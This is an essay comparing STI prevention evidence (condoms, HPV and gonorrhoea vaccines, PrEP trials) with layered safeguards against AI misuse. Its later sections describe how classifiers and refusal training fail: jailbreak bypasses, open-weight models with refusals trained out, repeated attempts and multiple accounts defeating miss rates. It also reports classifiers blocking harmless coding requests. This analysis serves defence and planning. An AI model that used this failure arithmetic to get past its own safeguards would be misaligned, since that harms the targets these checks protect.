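# Vaccines, condoms and AI misuse: what the prevention of sexually transmitted infections shows about combining technical safeguards with measures aimed at the people involved

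## Background: how condoms, vaccines and AI safeguards reduce risk

Sexually transmitted infections (STIs) pass from one person to another mainly through sexual contact. More than 30 bacteria, viruses and parasites can spread this way, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sexually transmitted infections (STIs)* (2025). In 2020, people aged 15 to 49 caught an estimated 374 million infections of four types: chlamydia, gonorrhoea, syphilis and trichomoniasis. All four are generally curable. The other common STIs are viral: HIV, herpes, hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer.

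Prevention of sexually transmitted infections (STIs) has long combined technical tools, such as condoms, vaccines and preventive medicines, with measures aimed at people, such as testing, advice and treatment for the partners of anyone found to have an infection. Health agencies have measured both for decades. Companies that run AI systems face a similar planning problem. They build technical safeguards against misuse and also check and monitor users, but their measurements go back only a few years. The evidence from STI prevention can help them if AI safeguards work in a similar way, which is far from obvious.

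### What an infection needs

An STI can spread when an infectious person has sexual contact with a susceptible one, meaning someone without immunity or other protection. Prevention can act on the contact or on either partner. A condom makes the contact less likely to transmit the infection, an antibiotic cures the infectious partner, and a vaccine protects the susceptible one. Infectious partners are hard to reach because most curable STIs cause no symptoms, as WHO notes, and people seldom seek treatment for an infection they do not know they have.

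Epidemiologists measure the potential of an infection to spread with the basic reproduction number, or R0: the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Above 1, each case more than replaces itself and the infection spreads. Below 1, it dies out. Ong, Unemo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond behavioural change*, name three things that set R0 for an STI, and *Sexually transmitted infections in polygamous mating systems* combines the same three in its definition. In the simplest case they multiply:

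R0 = β × n × D

Here β is the probability that a contact transmits the infection, n is the number of contacts in a given period, and D is how long a person stays infectious. Suppose, with invented figures, that one contact in four transmits the infection, that people have one new partner a month, and that an infection lasts eight months. R0 is then 0.25 × 1 × 8, or 2. If either condoms cut β by a third or quicker treatment cuts D by a third, R0 falls to about 1.3 and the infection still spreads. With both measures, R0 falls to about 0.9 and the infection dwindles.

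Ong and colleagues use this framework to argue against relying too heavily on individual behaviour. They accept that condom promotion can lower β, but they would put more effort into testing and treatment, which shorten D, and vaccines, which reduce the number of susceptible people an infected person can meet. The formula is a simplification because it treats everyone as having the same number of partners. In practice, a small group with many partners catches and passes on a disproportionate share of infections, so health services often concentrate on that group.

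Vaccination can also protect people who never receive it. When enough others are protected, the infection spreads less, so unprotected people are exposed to it less often. This effect, called herd protection, depends on transmission from person to person, so a measure that protects one person from one accident does not produce it.

### How a condom and a vaccine work

From here on, "barrier" means a technical measure that lowers the chance that one exposure leads to harm. Condoms and vaccines are both barriers, but they work on different timescales.

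A condom physically blocks pathogens. Laboratory studies have found latex essentially impermeable to particles the size of STI pathogens, according to the *Fact Sheet for Public Health Personnel* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). HIV, gonorrhoea and chlamydia travel in genital fluids, which a condom contains, but herpes, syphilis and HPV also pass between areas of skin that it leaves bare, so it protects less well against them. A condom also protects only during the act in which it is used. Because a single act with an infectious partner can be enough to transmit an infection, somebody has to apply one correctly at every exposure.

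A vaccine changes the body in a way that lasts between exposures. The HPV vaccine, for example, contains shells made of the virus's outer protein, which have the virus's shape but none of its DNA. The immune system responds with antibodies that bind to the real virus and stop it from infecting cells. HPV is easy to block because it enters through small wounds and takes hours to get from the surface of a cell to the inside. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-attachment neutralization of HPV16 by antibodies derived from Gardasil-vaccinated women*, let HPV-like particles attach to cultured skin cells and waited three hours before adding blood serum from vaccinated women. The serum still blocked almost all infection, even at a 250-fold dilution. *Plasmablast, memory B cell and T follicular helper cell responses* reports that antibody levels from one HPV vaccine have lasted nearly 20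 years without waning.

Vaccination gives lasting protection, and nobody has to remember to use it each time they have sex. The HPV vaccine covers only certain types of the virus and does not cure an existing infection, so it works best before a person's first exposure. Vaccines also differ in how they protect people. *The potential impact of a vaccine on Neisseria gonorrhoeae prevalence among heterosexuals*, a modelling study of a possible gonorrhoea vaccine, separates a vaccine's effect on the chance of catching the infection from its effect on the chance of passing it on. A vaccine that only made people less likely to pass on the infection would not directly benefit its recipients, but it would still protect their partners.

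Researchers distinguish a barrier's efficacy, which is the protection it gives under trial conditions, from its effectiveness, which is the protection it gives in ordinary use, including lapses. In *Efficacy and durability of immediate versus delayed single-dose HPV vaccination*, Barnabas, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured efficacy by randomly assigning young women in Kenya to an HPV vaccine or a control vaccine. Their main result included only women with no sign of past or present infection with the two most dangerous HPV types. One dose was 99.3% efficacious against persistent infection with those types 54 months into the study.

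The best-known figure for condoms measures effectiveness. In Cochrane's *Using condoms consistently reduces sexual transmission of HIV infection*, Weller and Davis-Beaty (2002) pooled studies of heterosexual couples in which one partner had HIV. Among couples who always used condoms, about 1.1 partners in 100 caught the virus each year, against about 5.8 among couples who never did, a reduction of roughly 80%. The reviewers call this effectiveness because the studies recorded whether couples used condoms every time but not whether they used them correctly. The vaccine's 99% is a different kind of figure and concerns a different virus, so comparing it with the 80% for condoms doesn't show that the vaccine is the better barrier.

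Neither measure includes uptake, the share of people who have the barrier at all, which can matter more than any laboratory result. Barnabas and colleagues report that 27% of adolescent girls worldwide had received an HPV vaccine in 2023. The rest could benefit from the vaccine only through any herd protection they got from those who had received it.

### AI misuse and the safeguards against it

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes. This excludes accidents and cases where an AI system does damage that nobody asked for. Misuse usually involves a provider that runs the AI system, a user who sends it requests, and a target whom the misuse would harm.

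One example of AI misuse is a cyberattack, in which a user asks an AI system to find a weakness in a hospital's network and help break in. This is difficult for the provider to handle because the hospital's own staff might ask for much the same help to repair the weakness. Another example is help with a biological weapon, which is rarer and potentially far worse. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make such a weapon, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The dangerous knowledge again overlaps with useful knowledge, because developing vaccines also depends on research on pathogens.

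Providers rely on four main safeguards, all of which appear in Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, through examples of good refusals and through rewards for answers that human raters prefer.
- A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those that look harmful.
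- Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in what a user does over time, including patterns that no single request would reveal.
- Restricted access limits who can use a model, or some of its abilities, for instance to researchers whose identity the provider has verified.

Refusal training and automated checks on requests and answers work at each request, much as a condom works at each sex act, although users don't decide whether they are switched on. Monitoring and restricted access are closer to what STI programmes do with partners. They are partner-level measures, meaning that they target the other party to an exposure. When the brief appeared in July 2025, all the Forum's member companies mentioned refusal training and automated checks in their published safety frameworks, but only some mentioned account monitoring. The brief still classed identity checks as experimental or proposed.

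A repair to the target's systems is more like a vaccine than refusal training is. Refusal training makes a lasting change to the provider's model, but it does not protect the target if the attacker switches to another model. A repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model the attacker uses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of using AI to patch flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, before attackers with AI can exploit them. Like the HPV vaccine, which does not clear an existing infection, a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

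All of these safeguards have gaps. Attackers regularly find bypasses, often called jailbreaks, that get a system to do what its safeguards should block. Providers have little control over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and alter. A user who does so can leave out the classifier and undo the refusal training. Bengio and colleagues also report important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because models and attacks change faster than researchers can study them. In the terms of STI research, the field has some figures for efficacy but few for effectiveness.

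### Earlier comparisons and the Swiss cheese picture

People have compared computer security with sexual health since at least the 1980s. In 1988, when AIDS was prominent in the news, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet. *A History of Virulence* (Casilli, 2010) quotes a news agency report from that year in which security experts promised that "safe computing, like safe sex, is attainable". The president of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, made the comparison with STIs explicit in an editorial called "A Hygiene Lesson". *Bugs* (McKinney and Mulvin, 2019) traces similar comparisons with HIV through the 1990s.

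These comparisons mostly served to explain a new danger or to frighten people about it, and they did not draw on measurements of what prevents infections. In *Hacking Away at the Counterculture*, an essay written soon after the Morris incident, Ross raised the deeper objection that a computer virus, unlike a biological one, has an author with intentions. This objection applies with more force to the misuse of AI, because the user may be deliberately trying to defeat the safeguard, whereas bacteria adapt to antibiotics without planning to.

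More recent work borrows from public health more carefully, though for other purposes. In *AI Governance*, Wagner, Doerr and Schmit argue for starting with flexible, often voluntary standards for AI instead of statutes. They base this on harm reduction, the principle that a workable measure that reduces harm may be preferable to an ideal one that faces practical obstacles. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that cybersecurity lacks standard definitions of the populations at risk and reliable measures of outcomes, both of which STI research has, and proposes a national system to supply them. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) draws on antibiotic resistance research to think about populations of AI agents that evolve away from human interests, a different problem from misuse. A published comparison of AI misuse with STI prevention does not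 seem to exist, so the following sections bring the two bodies of evidence together.

AI developers and their advisers usually borrow ideas from accident prevention. The British psychologist James Reason, who studied disasters in complex systems such as aviation and nuclear power, developed what became known as the Swiss cheese model from 1990 onwards. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. The *International AI Safety Report* used the model's name in its first edition, in January 2025, for "defence in depth", the practice of combining several imperfect safeguards. The November update included a diagram of the slices, with layers running from training through deployment to monitoring and, last, society's resilience.

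The Swiss cheese model, which pictures safeguards as slices with holes, gives a good reason to use more than one safeguard. It is less useful for estimating how much protection a given set provides, because that depends on whether the holes fall in different places. The Frontier Model Forum therefore asks for layers with "uncorrelated failure modes". Chance plays a large part in lining up the holes in an accident, but an attacker can search for a place where they already line up. The model also assumes that every slice is in place, although some AI systems run with few safeguards or none, and it leaves out what the user and the target do.

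The value of layered AI safeguards may depend, like that of barriers against STIs, on whether the layers fail independently, how widely they are used and how both parties behave. STI researchers have had to measure all three. If the layers fail independently, a planner can multiply their miss rates (the share of harmful attempts each one fails to stop) to estimate the share that gets past every layer, which will be very small. If the layers tend to fail on the same attempts, the true share could be many times larger.

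## Finding out who controls each barrier and whom it protects

A barrier's miss rate applies only when the barrier is in place, and an unused condom prevents no infections. Before measuring a barrier, a planner can ask who must act for it to work, who can remove it, who can see whether it is there, and whom it protects. The table below gives the answers for three barriers against STIs and three against AI misuse. One of the STI barriers, PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis), is medicine that a person without HIV takes to avoid catching it.

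| Barrier | Who must act | Who can remove it | Who can see whether it is in place | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condom | Both partners, at every act | Either partner | Usually both partners | Both partners |
| Vaccine | The recipient, once or a few times | Nobody, though protection can fade | Neither partner, without a record or a blood test | The recipient, and others through any herd protection |
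| PrEP | The recipient, every day for most tablets or twice a year for one injection | The recipient, by stopping | The recipient, and anyone who tests her blood | The recipient, against HIV only |
| Safety classifier | The provider, at every request | The provider, or a user who finds a bypass | The provider, and the user when it blocks something | The target |
| Training a model to decline | The provider, before release | The provider, a user who finds a bypass, or anyone who can alter the model's files | The provider, by testing, and the user when the model declines | The target, against misuse of that model |
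| Repaired software at the target | The software's maker and whoever installs the repair | Whoever runs the target's systems | Whoever runs the systems, and an attacker who probes them | The target, against any use of that flaw |

The table lists the same two people in every column for the condom, but three different parties for the classifier. One party runs the classifier, another may want it removed, and a third needs its protection.

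### One condom, two people

A couple using a condom share a single layer of protection, even though people say that both partners are "using protection". The same condom protects each partner from any infection the other may have, so if it breaks, both lose their protection at the same moment. The review *Vaginal microbicides for reducing the risk of sexual acquisition of HIV infection* notes that the male condom protects against both catching and passing on HIV, but that both partners have to agree to use it.

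A barrier that both partners must agree to use is more likely to go unused than one that a person can use alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that each partner is willing to use a condom 90% of the time, independently of the other. The couple will use one 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If each partner instead had a separate barrier and used it 90% of the time, and either barrier was enough to stop transmission, at least one would be in place 99% of the time.

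Condoms work as well as they do because both partners usually want to avoid infection. Either could catch an infection or carry one without knowing it. Both can normally see whether the condom is on, so neither has to rely on the other's word. Condoms are a much weaker safeguard when the partners' interests or power differ.

### Asking, refusing and removing

Many women cannot even ask their partner to use a condom. Aboagye, Ahinkorah and colleagues (2024) pooled surveys of 50,337 married or cohabiting women in 11 countries of sub-Saharan Africa in *Female genital mutilation and safer sex negotiation among women in sexual unions*. About half (50.9%) said they could ask, from 35.7% in Guinea to 79.4% in Kenya. The share was 35.2% among women with no schooling and 79.5% among those with higher education. If anything, these figures overstate women's control over condom use, because a woman's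 partner may still refuse when she asks.

Some people have sex without a condom because a partner refuses to use one. In *HIV Preventive Measures' Adoption Among Men Who Have Sex With Men*, a review of research from West and Central Africa, Afolabi, Arrey and Poudel (2026) describe a Nigerian survey of 145 men. About 90% said they used condoms consistently for anal sex, yet 20% had gone without one in the past year when a partner refused. Because those figures total more than 100%, some men who reported consistent use must also have gone without a condom after a refusal, unless the questions covered different periods. *Reproductive Coercion by Intimate Partners* found that 39% of a Canadian sample of 427 people had at some time had a partner who refused a condom and forced them to have sex without one.

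*Sexual Power and HIV Risk, South Africa* (Pettifor, Measham and colleagues, 2004) found that, among sexually experienced women aged 15 to 24, those with little control in their relationship were about twice as likely to use condoms inconsistently. Women whose most recent partner had forced them to have sex were nearly six times as likely to do so, though with a wide margin of error (1.9 to 17.9). The study found no direct association between low power and HIV infection, so its evidence is more about condom use than about infection. These associations also don't prove that low power causes inconsistent condom use. *Condom Negotiation, HIV Testing, and HIV Risks among Women* found that women in Cape Town who were afraid to discuss condoms had more unprotected sex, but they also reported more drinking, which could account for part of the difference.

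A partner can also agree to a condom and then take it off. Latimer, Vodstrcil and colleagues (2018), in *Non-consensual condom removal, reported by patients at a sexual health clinic*, surveyed patients in Melbourne. They counted cases where a partner removed a condom without consent or never put it on despite a request, excluding those where the patient had willingly continued. Of the patients surveyed, 32% of the women and 19% of the men who have sex with men had experienced this at least once. Of the 346 women affected, 147 reported an occasion when they had not realised until afterwards, so although a condom is visible, people do not always notice when a partner isn't wearing one.

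The Melbourne figures do not give a rate for the general population, because they come from people attending a sexual health clinic, and only 41% of the women and 31% of the men there completed the survey. *A UK survey of young people's views on condom removal during sex* reports that other surveys of women have produced figures of 12% and higher, and even 12% is far too common for a planner to treat as a rare event.

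### When one person can protect herself

*Characteristics of Women Enrolled into a Randomized Clinical Trial* explains that these problems led researchers to look for methods that a woman could use without a man's participation or consent. PrEP is one such method, and her partner cannot remove it as he could a condom.

The VOICE trial, reported in *Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015), showed that this was not enough. It enrolled 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe and randomly assigned each to one of five daily products: a tablet of the HIV drug tenofovir, a tablet combining tenofovir with a second drug, a placebo tablet, a vaginal gel containing tenofovir, or a placebo gel. During the trial 312 women caught HIV, a rate of 5.7 per 100 women per year. No drug product changed the infection rate by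 a statistically significant amount. The estimates ranged from 14.5% fewer infections with the tenofovir gel to 49% more with the tenofovir tablet.

Most of the women were not using the products. In interviews they reported taking 90% of their doses, and counts of returned tablets and applicators suggested 86%. But in the three groups given an active drug, the researchers found it in only 25% to 30% of the blood samples they tested. At least half of the women sampled in each of those groups had no detectable drug at any quarterly visit. A woman's partner could not remove this kind of barrier, but nobody else could see whether she was using it, so the researchers needed laboratory tests to find out.

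Women who could use a product privately were still affected by other people's opinions. Some VOICE participants, when interviewed, mentioned doubts that the products worked, the products' association with HIV infection, and a lack of social support for taking part. *How men influence young women taking PrEP*, a study in western Kenya by Agot, Onyango and colleagues (2024), describes how a male partner's objections can affect whether a young woman takes her tablets consistently. Tablets are hard to hide, and *I Just Stopped Taking PrEP Without a Reason*, a South African study, notes that people mistake the packaging for HIV treatment.

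A partner who cannot block the use of a barrier may still be able to help with it. Marrazzo and colleagues contrast VOICE with Partners PrEP, a trial among couples in which one partner had HIV and both knew it. In Partners PrEP, the same two kinds of tablet cut infections among women by 71% and 66%. *Model-based predictions of protective HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis adherence levels in cisgender women* reports that the drug was undetectable in 19% of samples from women taking the combined tablet in Partners PrEP, compared with 71% in VOICE. The partners' involvement probably contributed to this difference, but the women in the two trials also differed. The VOICE participants were mostly young and unmarried, and those who did take their medicine resembled the women in Partners PrEP in age and marital status.

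PURPOSE 1, a later trial in South Africa and Uganda, tested lenacapavir, an HIV drug that leaves the user much less to do because a clinician injects it under the skin every 26 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 5,338 young women without HIV, nearly all aged 16 to 25, to lenacapavir or to one of two daily tablets, one of which was the combination that had failed in VOICE. Every woman received both injections and tablets, but only one of the two contained an active drug, and she did not know which. Since effective PrEP already existed, a group given only placebos would have been unethical. The researchers instead estimated the background rate of infection from signs of recent HIV infection among the 8,094 women they tested at screening.

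| Group in PURPOSE 1 | Women | HIV infections | Infections per 100 women per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenacapavir, twice a year | 2,134 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer daily tablet | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 |
| Older daily tablet, as in VOICE | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 |
| Background estimate, no PrEP | 8,094 | – | 2.41 |

The infection rate with the newer tablet was statistically indistinguishable from the rate expected without PrEP. Blood tests again showed that the reason was low use. Most of the women sampled in the tablet groups were taking fewer than two tablets a week, and their use declined over time, whereas more than 90% of injections were given on time. The trial compared different drugs as well as different schedules, so it cannot show exactly how much of lenacapavir's advantage came from the schedule. But the odds of infection were about one-ninth as high among women who took the newer tablet at least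 twice a week as among those who took it less often, which suggests that missed doses were the main problem.

The main analysis found no infections in the lenacapavir group, but *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis*, US guidance from 2025, mentions two that came to light later. One was in a woman who had stopped the injections and whose drug level had fallen too low. Two infections among more than 2,000 women is still a remarkable result, and *Zero HIV Acquisitions With Twice‐Yearly Subcutaneous Lenacapavir for PrEP* (Kiwanuka, Malahleha and colleagues, 2026) reports none during a further 52 weeks in which participants knew what they were receiving.

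An injection is also easier to keep private. Sex workers in Zimbabwe liked it partly because there were no tablets for anyone to find, according to *Values and preferences of female sex workers in Zimbabwe*. It also leaves a clinic record, unlike a tablet taken at home. But it protects the woman against fewer infections than a condom does. All three groups in PURPOSE 1 had about 50 new cases of chlamydia, gonorrhoea or trichomoniasis per 100 women per year, because HIV drugs do nothing against these infections. A condom would have helped prevent all three infections if the partner had agreed to use one.

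### The AI case has three parties

An AI provider does not have to negotiate its safeguards with users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a recent example. In June 2026 the company released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, including safety classifiers and training to decline dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. After researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 users did not have to ask for the classifier, agree to it or remember to use it.

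This central control avoids the problem that made VOICE fail, at least for models that stay on the provider's own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model takes over the controls listed in the provider's column of the table. Central control also lets one company's decision weaken the barrier for everyone at once, and the company has mixed motives because refusals annoy paying customers.

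The larger difference is that a condom protects both partners who put up with it, whereas a classifier does not protect the user from his own requests. Honest users mostly experience it as an inconvenience. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and the new one interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. A user planning an attack has good reason to get rid of the classifier. The hospital he means to attack would want it kept but has no say in the decision.

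The closest match to this user in the STI evidence is the man who secretly removes a condom, though the match is poor. He exposes himself to infection as well as his partner, and his partner can notice what he has done. In the Melbourne survey, 135 women reported an occasion when they noticed that the condom was gone and stopped. A hospital cannot notice that a stranger has got past a classifier on somebody else's computers, so the provider has to watch for this on its behalf.

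It therefore matters who can check the provider. In the VOICE trial, participants controlled the barrier themselves and reported about three times as much use as their blood samples supported. There is no evidence that AI companies exaggerate to that degree, but a planner should want a check equivalent to the blood test. Fable 5 had something similar. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. The people whom misuse would target had no way to check the safeguards themselves.

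### Where to put the vaccine

If the user and the target have no shared interest to build on, protection that doesn't need the user's cooperation looks attractive. In STI prevention, a vaccine gives its recipient this kind of protection. Similar protection against AI misuse can go in the model, by training it to decline harmful requests, or in the target, by repairing its software.

Training works much like vaccination. The provider exposes the model in advance to examples of what it should resist, as the HPV vaccine does for the immune system, and the change lasts from one request to the next. But training protects people other than the model, so it is closer to a possible gonorrhoea vaccine that would protect only the recipient's partners. Such a vaccine could slow an epidemic without reaching everyone, because bacteria do not seek out unvaccinated hosts. An attacker, however, will look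 for a less guarded model or a bypass. If he has the model's files, he can also train the refusals out again, whereas a sexual partner cannot undo a vaccination.

A repair, like a vaccine, protects the party at risk directly. The hospital needs no cooperation from the attacker and does not have to know that he exists. A trained model has to judge whether a request comes from an attacker or from the hospital's own staff, but a repair does not depend on that judgement. Closing the flaw stops every intruder who relies on it, whatever he told the model. Antibodies don't require a similar judgement either, because nobody has a legitimate use for an HPV infection.

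A software repair protects less broadly than an HPV vaccine. The vaccine prepares the body for any later exposure to the types it covers, and those types change slowly. A repair closes one flaw in a product that may have many others, and the next version may add more. Somebody also has to install the repair, so giving targets control over their own protection does not guarantee that they will use it, just as it did not for the women in VOICE. An update that installs itself would be closer to lenacapavir because it depends less on the user remembering to act.

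Herd protection mostly disappears as well, because a person who chooses whom to attack may respond to a repair at one hospital by attacking another. It remains when a malicious program spreads from machine to machine, as Robert Morris's did in 1988, because each repaired machine is one fewer that can infect the unrepaired ones. Some misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, leaves no software to repair. The equivalent protection for the target would then be a vaccine, given to people before anyone released the pathogen.

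Stricter safeguards on the model can also slow down repairs at the target, unless defenders have another way to get help finding flaws, as the organisations with access to Mythos 5 do. Defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it, and finding flaws is among the tasks that Anthropic's classifiers block as ambiguous. Training a model to decline those tasks would have the same drawback.

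## Measuring what one barrier does

Researchers usually measure how much harm a barrier prevents by comparing the rate of harm among people who have the barrier with the rate among people who don't. The result depends heavily on which people the researchers compare, what they count as harm and how long they keep counting.

### Condoms and HIV

Cochrane screened 4,709 references and based its figure of roughly 80% for condoms on 14 studies of couples in which one partner had HIV. Such couples are useful to study because the other partner is known to be exposed to the virus, which is not true of most people. The review compared 13 groups who always used condoms with 10 groups who never did, and left out people who used them sometimes.

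The reviewers counted infections per 100 person-years. A person-year is one person followed for a year, or two people followed for six months each. The exact rates were 1.14 for "always" users and 5.75 for "never" users.

Both rates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.56 to 2.04 for "always" users and 3.16 to 9.66 for "never" users. The least favourable ends of the two ranges would give a reduction of 35%, and the most favourable ends would give 94%. Errors that large in both rates at once are unlikely, but the 80% figure is still imprecise.

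The "never" rate is the less reliable of the two. Rates varied among the 10 groups behind it, so the reviewers took their figure from the studies with the longest follow-up, which mostly involved partners of people who had haemophilia or had received blood transfusions. Those couples may have differed from the "always" users in age, health or how often they had sex. Spittal, Pirkis and Gurrin (2015), in *Meta-analysis of incidence rate data in the presence of zero events*, also criticise the review for adding up infections and years of observation across studies. This method gives an unbiased answer only if the underlying rates are the same in every study, which they consider unrealistic.

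The 80% figure measures effectiveness, so it includes cases where condoms broke or went on too late. It also relies on couples' own reports. If some who said they always used condoms occasionally went without, truly consistent use protects better than the review suggests. But couples who always use condoms may also be more careful in other ways, which would make condoms seem more effective than they are.

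A randomised trial would deal with that second problem, because chance would decide who used condoms. No such trial exists for condoms and HIV. Researchers would have to ask some couples to go without condoms knowing that one partner had the virus, which would be unethical. In *Confused about condoms?*, an article for clinicians, Willard Cates, then president of the research organisation Family Health International, called a randomised trial the ideal design but said it was not possible.

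### Why a small yearly risk grows

A yearly rate understates what happens to a couple who stay together. If the rate stays constant, the chance of catching the infection at least once is:

risk = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

For a "never" user, the rate is 0.0575 a year, so the risk over ten years is 1 − e^(−0.575), or about 44%. For an "always" user, it is about 11%. The table applies the same formula to shorter and longer periods.

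| Years with an infected partner | Risk, always using condoms | Risk, never using condoms | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 44% | 75% |
| 30 | 29% | 82% | 65% |

The condom works equally well throughout, but the reduction shrinks because a person can catch HIV only once. After 30 years most "never" users already have the virus, while "always" users are still becoming infected. A planner who takes "80% protection" to mean an 80% reduction over a lifetime will expect too much. The formula is a simplification, since it gives every couple the same constant rate.

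The same arithmetic applies to someone who keeps trying to misuse an AI system. Suppose a safety classifier misses 1 in 1,000 harmful attempts, a figure invented for illustration. A company could say it stops 99.9% of harmful attempts, but a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000).

Real attempts are not independent, and the miss rate alone can't show how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 users make 1,000 attempts each, and 1,000 of these million attempts succeed. The miss rate is 1 in 1,000 however the successes are distributed among users. If they fall at random, 63% of users get through at least once. If every user succeeds exactly once, all of them get through. If one user has found a bypass that works every time and nobody else succeeds, only 0.1% of users get through.

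Real results can differ from 63% for several reasons. Resending a blocked request will mostly produce the same block, so 1,000 copies may be little more likely to succeed than one. But a determined user changes his approach after each failure, and once something works he can reuse it or pass it on. HIV differs in this respect, because failing to spread during one sex act does not make the virus better at spreading during the next. The calculation also assumes that one success is enough. That may be true of a single dangerous instruction, but breaking into a network takes many steps, and each step gives the classifier another chance to block the user.

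Account bans help by cutting the number of attempts. If the provider in the example closes an account after 100 attempts, the user's chance of success falls from 63% to about 10%. Making the classifier ten times better would have the same effect without a ban. The benefit disappears if the user can open ten accounts and make 100 attempts from each, so a ban does little unless the provider can recognise him when he comes back.

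### The HPV vaccine and cancer

The 99.3% efficacy that Barnabas and colleagues found in Kenya was against persistent infection with two types of HPV, but most people mainly want to avoid cancer, which can take decades to develop. In *Extended follow-up of invasive cervical cancer risk after quadrivalent HPV vaccination*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted cancers, using national registers to follow 926,362 girls and women in Sweden, born between 1985 and 2001, for up to 18 years. About 40% received at least one vaccine dose during that time. There were 930 cases of invasive cervical cancer, 97 of them among vaccinated women.

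| Age at first dose | Reduction in cervical cancer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 16 | 79% | 68% to 87% |
| 17 to 19 | 46% | 24% to 61% |
| 20 or over | 24% | −8% to 46% |

The interval for women first vaccinated at 20 or older includes zero, so the study does not show that the vaccine protected them. The age pattern likely arose because many older recipients already had HPV, which the vaccine cannot clear. Girls vaccinated before 17 showed no sign of losing protection 13 to 15 years later. By age 34, about 30 in 100,000 of them had developed cervical cancer, compared with about 180 in 100,000 unvaccinated women.

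Among women vaccinated at 17 or later, the study found no statistically significant reduction in cancer in the first nine years, but a reduction of 46% in years 10 to 12 and 77% in years 13 to 15. The early cancers had probably begun with infections caught before vaccination. A researcher who stopped after nine years could have concluded that vaccinating this group was pointless.

The Kenyan trial's 99% and the Swedish study's 79% are compatible because they measure different things. The main Kenyan result left out women with signs of past or present infection with the two types and counted only infections with those types. The Swedish study counted every cervical cancer, whichever HPV type had caused it, and included girls whether or not they had already been infected. It may understate the vaccine's effect, because it probably misclassified a few vaccinated women as unvaccinated and herd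 protection may have lowered the risk in the unvaccinated group.

The result could also be biased in the other direction, because families chose whether to vaccinate. Among girls whose parents had the most education, 47% were vaccinated, compared with 23% of those whose parents had the least. Wu and colleagues adjusted for education, income and several other factors, but the registers have no data on smoking or sexual activity. Such differences seem unlikely to explain a 79% reduction, especially since a randomised trial had already found that vaccination prevents the infections that cause the disease. The next vaccine had not been tested in such a trial when its observational results began to attract attention.

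### A promising vaccine that failed its trials

The vaccine 4CMenB, sold as Bexsero, protects against meningococcal B disease, which can cause meningitis. The bacterium responsible is closely related to the one that causes gonorrhoea, so it was plausible that the vaccine would protect against gonorrhoea too. *Defining the Efficacy of Meningococcal B Vaccines Against Gonococcal Acquisition* (Seib and Grulich, 2026) reviews the evidence. A meta-analysis of observational studies had estimated that two doses reduced the risk of gonorrhoea by 38%.

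Many of those studies compared people who had gonorrhoea with people who had chlamydia. Both groups had caught an STI, so their sex lives were presumably similar, and nobody expected the vaccine to affect chlamydia. If a smaller share of the gonorrhoea group than of the chlamydia group had been vaccinated, the vaccine had apparently protected people against gonorrhoea. In South Australia, researchers compared 1,613 people with gonorrhoea and 7,609 with chlamydia and estimated that the vaccine was 39% effective against gonorrhoea.

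The method fails if the two groups differ in some other way that affects vaccination. Seib and Grulich cite some evidence that people with gonorrhoea tend to be poorer than people with chlamydia. If poorer people are also less likely to get vaccinated, a useless vaccine will appear to work. In a Northern California study, for example, vaccination was associated with 23% less gonorrhoea when the researchers adjusted only for race and ethnicity. The difference fell to 1% when they also adjusted for gender, insurance, neighbourhood deprivation and HIV status.

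The GoGoVax trial in Australia avoided the problem by randomly assigning men to 4CMenB or a salt-water placebo. Neither the men nor the researchers knew who had received which. The main analysis covered 587 gay and bisexual men at high risk of gonorrhoea. The rate of first infections was 48.1 per 100 person-years with the vaccine and 47.8 with the placebo. (By the formula used for condoms, a steady rate of 48 means that about 38% of the men would catch gonorrhoea within a year, rather than 48%.) The estimated efficacy was −0.5%, with a confidence interval from −26% to 20%. A small benefit is therefore possible in men like these, but the observational studies' efficacy estimate of 38% lies well outside the interval.

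An earlier French trial, DOXYVAC, gave a less clear result. *Doxycycline prophylaxis and meningococcal group B vaccine* (2024) reports that the trial randomly assigned men in Paris to 4CMenB or no vaccine, and separately to doxyPEP (a dose of the antibiotic doxycycline after sex) or no doxyPEP. First gonorrhoea infections occurred at a rate of 58.3 per 100 person-years with the vaccine and 77.1 without it. After adjustment, the reduction was 22%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial could detect a large effect, since the rate of first chlamydia or syphilis infections was 8.8 with doxyPEP and 53.2 without it.

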